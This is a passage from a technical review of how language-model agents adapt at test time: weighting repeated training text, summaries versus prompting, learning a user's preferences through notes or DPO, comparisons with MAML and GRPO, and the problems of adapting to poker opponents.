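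This can reinforce mistakes. An agent that keeps opening the same empty cupboard produces text about opening that cupboard, and training on it makes the action more likely. The researchers therefore gave less weight to repeated phrases. A token in a phrase that has already appeared f times in earlier training text gets a weight of

1 / (1 + f), but never less than 0.05,

so a phrase seen three times before counts for a quarter as much as a new one.

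On household tasks in a text-based game, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 50.7 per cent of the time without adaptation. Training it on summaries of its progress raised this to 54.3 per cent, while putting such summaries in the prompt gave 49.3 per cent. Training thus did five points better than prompting, but the comparison covers only short summaries within one task, which contain nothing the agent hasn't already observed. A much smaller model, which started at 1.9 per cent, gained at most 3.6 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method mainly keeps a competent agent from drifting off course and doesn't teach it new skills.

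### Learning one person's preferences

A study with human users comes closer to examining adaptation to another agent. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), 30 people worked with a language-model agent on 20 tasks each, in writing or visual design. Users could correct the agent's plan, edit its drafts, send comments and change the criteria for judging the result.

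For some users, the agent turned this feedback into written notes about their preferences and working methods. For others, it used direct preference optimisation, a training method that makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. Here the preferred answer was the final version, after the user's corrections, and the rejected one was the agent's first draft. The researchers measured how well the agent's first draft for each new task met that user's criteria.

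Notes improved the success rate by 4.5 to 12.9 per cent, and weight updates improved it by 4.5 to 20.9 per cent. On held-out tasks, the gains were 3.2 to 6.6 per cent for notes and 4.8 to 5.2 per cent for weight updates. The two methods therefore did about equally well, but only five people tested each method in each field, and some people are easier to satisfy than others.

These users wanted the agent to succeed and explained what was wrong. A poker opponent hides its cards and intentions, so the agent would have to infer from wins and losses what a user would have written down.

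### How these updates differ from MAML

Unlike in MAML, the weight updates in these experiments did not start from weights trained for quick adaptation. Mirtaheri and colleagues attached a new adapter to a general-purpose model and used the same learning rate throughout. Fallah and colleagues found their learning rates by manual search on the task itself. Training collapsed within one or two batches if the rate was too high, and the defender had barely changed by the end of a batch if it was too low.

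These methods are therefore closer to the tracking agents in sumo or the fine-tuned Hanabi players than to MAML. Like the Hanabi players' training, a language model's original training doesn't select for weights that improve after a few updates. GRPO and self-distillation did poorly on their own, but this isn't evidence of how they would have done from a meta-trained starting point.

The context agents in the same comparisons had not been trained to adapt either. In Tic-Tac-Toe, MAGE's training helped far more than written reflections alone, so meta-training might also have strengthened the context agents.

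Combining context with GRPO partly supplies this missing training. Each update is computed with the model's past attempts in context, so it trains the model to use them, as RL²'s outer loop does before test time. Gradient updates had also improved small in-context agents on unfamiliar navigation and running tasks, although those agents kept no memory between episodes.

### From tasks to opponents

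The success of in-context adaptation on streams of tasks depends on the learned facts staying true. Learning the layout of a software library doesn't change the layout, but an opponent may change its play because the agent has learned it. The negotiating agent has a similar weakness, since its opponent model imitates average behaviour over the whole history and can be slow to reflect a recent change.

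GRPO would be hard to use against a real opponent, who would have to play the same hand 16 times without remembering the earlier attempts. The agent could practise against a simulated opponent, but it would also learn the simulation's errors. Methods that learn from single attempts avoid this problem, and the results of Fallah and colleagues suggest they can work within 100 scenarios.

Success is also a less reliable signal in poker than in software tasks scored by tests, because a bad bluff sometimes wins by chance. The best context rule in the task streams kept only successful attempts, which in poker would badly distort the agent's picture of its opponent. Suppose the agent bluffs ten times against a stranger who folds twice. The record would keep those two hands and omit the eight calls, so a player who folded 20% of the time would appear to always fold.
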